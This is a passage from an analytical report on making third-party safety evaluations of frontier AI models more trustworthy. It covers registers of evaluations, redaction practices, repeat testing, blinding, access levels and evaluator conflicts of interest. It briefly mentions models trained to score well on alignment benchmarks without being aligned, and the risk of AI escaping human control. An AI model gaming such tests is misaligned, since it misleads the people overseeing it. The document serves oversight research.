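| Access and time allowed | A favourable finding that rests on a short or shallow test |
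| Date when the result is due | A result that never appeared |

Kalkar and colleagues want something similar from licensed verification organisations, which would issue their findings whether favourable or not. Each finding would apply only to the version, uses and conditions listed in its record. The record would also list what the evaluator left out.

The register would mainly prevent selective publication. In the earlier example of 100 commissioned evaluations, 82% of the published findings were favourable (54 of 66). A register would show readers that another 34 results were missing, so the favourable share of all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 88%. Readers would then know not to rely on the 82%, and the developer would have a reason to publish the rest. If a developer does not want to reveal an unreleased model, the registrar could keep the entry sealed until the release or for a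 fixed period.

METR already publishes a partial list in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which shows its evaluations by model and date and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models are labelled "Partnership", while those of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen) are labelled "No company involvement". Comparing findings by label would therefore also mean comparing different companies' models.

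A harder problem is that evaluators may not know in advance which method to use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator bound to a registered plan might finish a test that had turned out to be worthless.

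A register should let evaluators depart from their plan as long as they date and explain each change. Luck is a likely explanation for an unexpected benefit in a drug trial, but a model that completes a dangerous task in an unplanned test has shown that it can do the task. The register should therefore accept evidence of danger from any sound test, but accept favourable verdicts only when the methods and thresholds were chosen beforehand.

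Even with a register, the developer could still choose the question and the evaluator. It could also run a test internally first and commission the outside version only once it expected a good result. And a threshold can be too lenient even if everyone agreed on it in advance.

### Publication and redaction

A right to publish prevents a more direct form of selective reporting, in which the developer keeps a finding from the public. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but did not use it. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced closer access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. The unused veto is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but it doesn't show how often developers use vetoes, because the public doesn't see vetoed reviews.

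Evaluators may also hold back even when developers have no veto. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers, METR acknowledges that its working relationships with them affected some of its choices. It offered them a "silent exit option", which appears to mean that a company could drop out without publicity, and it contested relatively few types of redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

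METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing. But METR, an unpaid evaluator, describes some of the pressures that critics attribute to fees. A right to publish would not remove those pressures. A register would at least prevent a company from withdrawing silently, because the evaluation would already be on record.

Where a developer has a legitimate secret to protect, readers need to know how much the redaction matters. Under the approach that METR set out in October 2026, an evaluator can disclose that the developer removed material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR (2026) had already tried a more detailed method in March, when it reviewed the five redactions in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It asked four questions:

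- What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Do the company's public reasons for removing it hold up?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Does any of the missing material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

Answers to these questions make it difficult to remove a finding secretly, but they don't let readers check the hidden evidence. A conclusion that depends on that evidence is only as credible as the evaluator. METR's heavily redacted November report on AI research shows how much readers may have to trust the evaluator, even when it describes what is missing.

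Preserving the evidence would let someone else check it later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists escrow, in which a third party holds sensitive material, among the ways to handle evaluators' notes. It also warns that giving the developer too much control over notes or records could undermine an assessment. If the evaluator and the developer later disagreed about a redacted passage, a reviewer acceptable to both could consult the stored notes.

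Anthropic has tried a quicker check on its own report. According to The Next Web, it gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the August risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a note that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. A model can search far more material in that time than a human evaluator could, so the check may well find honest mistakes. But Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions and decided how to use its findings.

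### Repeating the test

Having a second evaluator repeat a test can expose a first evaluator who was lenient or careless. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, where surprise re-checks were part of a set of reforms that cut false reports by about four-fifths. Nobody has measured the effect of re-checks alone on AI evaluators.

An independent body would not need to repeat every evaluation. If it re-tested a random 20%, an evaluator that did ten a year would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked that year. The body should choose both the cases and the second evaluator, because otherwise a developer could order repeats only of the results it disliked.

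The second team needs the same model as the first. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call for stable access, which would let evaluators keep using a model after the company replaces it. They argue that this also makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs. A repeat evaluation that finishes after release cannot stop that release, but it can still show which evaluators miss dangers.

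Evaluators cannot yet count on stable access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks whether participants in joint government testing can publish, replicate and continue an evaluation on their own. It examines one exercise on AI agents in which Kenya gained access through the exercise itself, and the public record did not specify how long that access would last or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends written, multi-year access terms.

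The two teams also have to define a test the same way. In July 2026 an international network of government bodies, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, issued guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member, says it expects such agreement to make evaluations easier to compare.

A repeat evaluation can be biased if the second evaluator knows the expected result. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment partly as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and claims. An evaluator who has read that a model scored below the threshold may stop testing once they get a similar score. But a company's internal results can also point evaluators to weak spots. Evaluators could limit this bias and still use those results if they ran their own tests and put the score on record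 before opening the developer's results.

### Hiding whose model it is

Evaluators can't favour a client if they don't know who it is. In the forensic experiment, experts' scores moved towards the side they believed had hired them. This suggests that hiding the client's identity should help, but no one appears to have tried it with AI evaluators.

Blinding is most practical for grading. One team could run biology or hacking tests on models from several developers, remove the names, mix the transcripts and pass them to graders. The mix could include an older model whose abilities are already known. If graders missed those abilities, researchers would know that their other low scores were unreliable. Some graders would still recognise a model by its style, so they should record which model they think they are grading to let researchers check whether the blinding worked.

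Blinding does not control how much effort goes into elicitation, because the team running the tests usually knows whose model it has. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices or review its risk report cannot be blinded. Blinding evaluators is also different from using blind test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that evaluates models on blind datasets. Secret questions stop a developer from preparing its model for the test, but they do not hide the developer's identity from the evaluator.

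### Levels of access

Restricting evaluators' access to a model can produce a favourable finding even if no one softens the report. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have, and they propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators ask questions and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
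| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internal workings and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

The information can include details of the training data, the company's own test results and its safeguards. The access levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that Europe's code of practice calls for but doesn't specify. The level names don't show how long evaluators had, so a report should state that separately. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days.

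Publishing the access level would help readers interpret a favourable finding. "No dangerous ability found at AL1 in four days" is a much weaker claim than the same finding at AL3 in a month. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks using a model's internals gave more robust results than questions alone, which supports giving evaluators deeper access. They add that more time and information can correct false alarms, so developers could benefit too.

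Deeper access creates security risks. An evaluator might leak a company's secrets or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. The second risk grows with the number of clients, but having more clients also makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with restricted accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Neither deeper access nor these safeguards limit what the developer can do with the report afterwards, so publication rules are still needed.

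### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to combine several of these protections in its AEF-1 standard of December 2025, which requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This ties access to the question being studied, but someone must still decide what is sufficient. Evaluators should be able to answer "we could not tell" when their access falls short, or the developer will benefit from the missing access.

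The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. It also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Reporting these disagreements is useful because a single agreed summary can omit the view of a minority who thought the model was dangerous.

The letter calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. The clearest mitigation is recusal, in which a person with a conflict takes no part in the work. METR says its own policy is to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Strict recusal would be difficult in such a small field. As a compromise, a developer's former employees could explain how its systems work but take no part in the final judgement.

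Bak-Coleman finds other gaps in AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. AEF-1 is also lenient about family and friends, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could close these gaps, but evaluators would still hope for future access. Rotating evaluators, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests as a protection against familiarity, would make that hope matter less, provided the developer does not control the rotation.

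The people who wrote the standard also have an interest in it. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and it is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Practitioners write the standards in many fields, and they know the work, but someone outside the forum should test whether evaluators who meet AEF-1 are more accurate.

### Reviewing many evaluations together

Anyone who combines AI evaluations in a systematic review will face the problems that made the alcohol reviews hard to interpret. Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by planning for them.

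They should record the funding of every evaluation under separate categories for fees, free computing, equipment, and grants from people with a stake in the developer or a competitor. A single yes-or-no entry would not distinguish METR's free credit from Accenture's contract. They should also allow an "unknown" entry, because a missing declaration does not mean that there was no tie. In the heart trials, only one of the 30 earlier papers reported a financial relationship between an investigator and industry, while every later paper with a disclosure section reported at least one consulting relationship. New disclosure rules probably explain this change more than any change in behaviour does.

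Reviewers therefore need to search for past ties as well as current declarations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives two examples of what a search of staff pages can find. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding advisor at Transluce. A reviewer who read only the declarations in each report could easily miss both ties, though neither shows that anyone's findings are biased.

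The people who code each report's conclusions should not see who paid for it. An assistant can remove the names of the developer, evaluator and funder before two coders read each report independently. The coders should rate the verdict and the strength of the evidence separately, and agree beforehand which result the developer would have wanted.

The analysis should then group evaluations by evaluator. Dattani's roles suggest that even grouping by organisation may be too fine, so a reviewer could repeat the analysis with closely connected evaluators merged, as Golder and McCambridge did with networks of co-authors. If merging or leaving out two or three groups removes a difference between paid and unpaid work, the difference may only reflect how those groups work.

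Reviewers should also compare similar work, such as attacks on safeguards with other attacks, and AL1 tests with other AL1 tests. If a register of evaluations existed, they could count the unpublished ones and recalculate the result, first assuming that all of them were favourable and then that none were. Without a register, even a review that follows every other rule here may describe only what developers and evaluators chose to publish.
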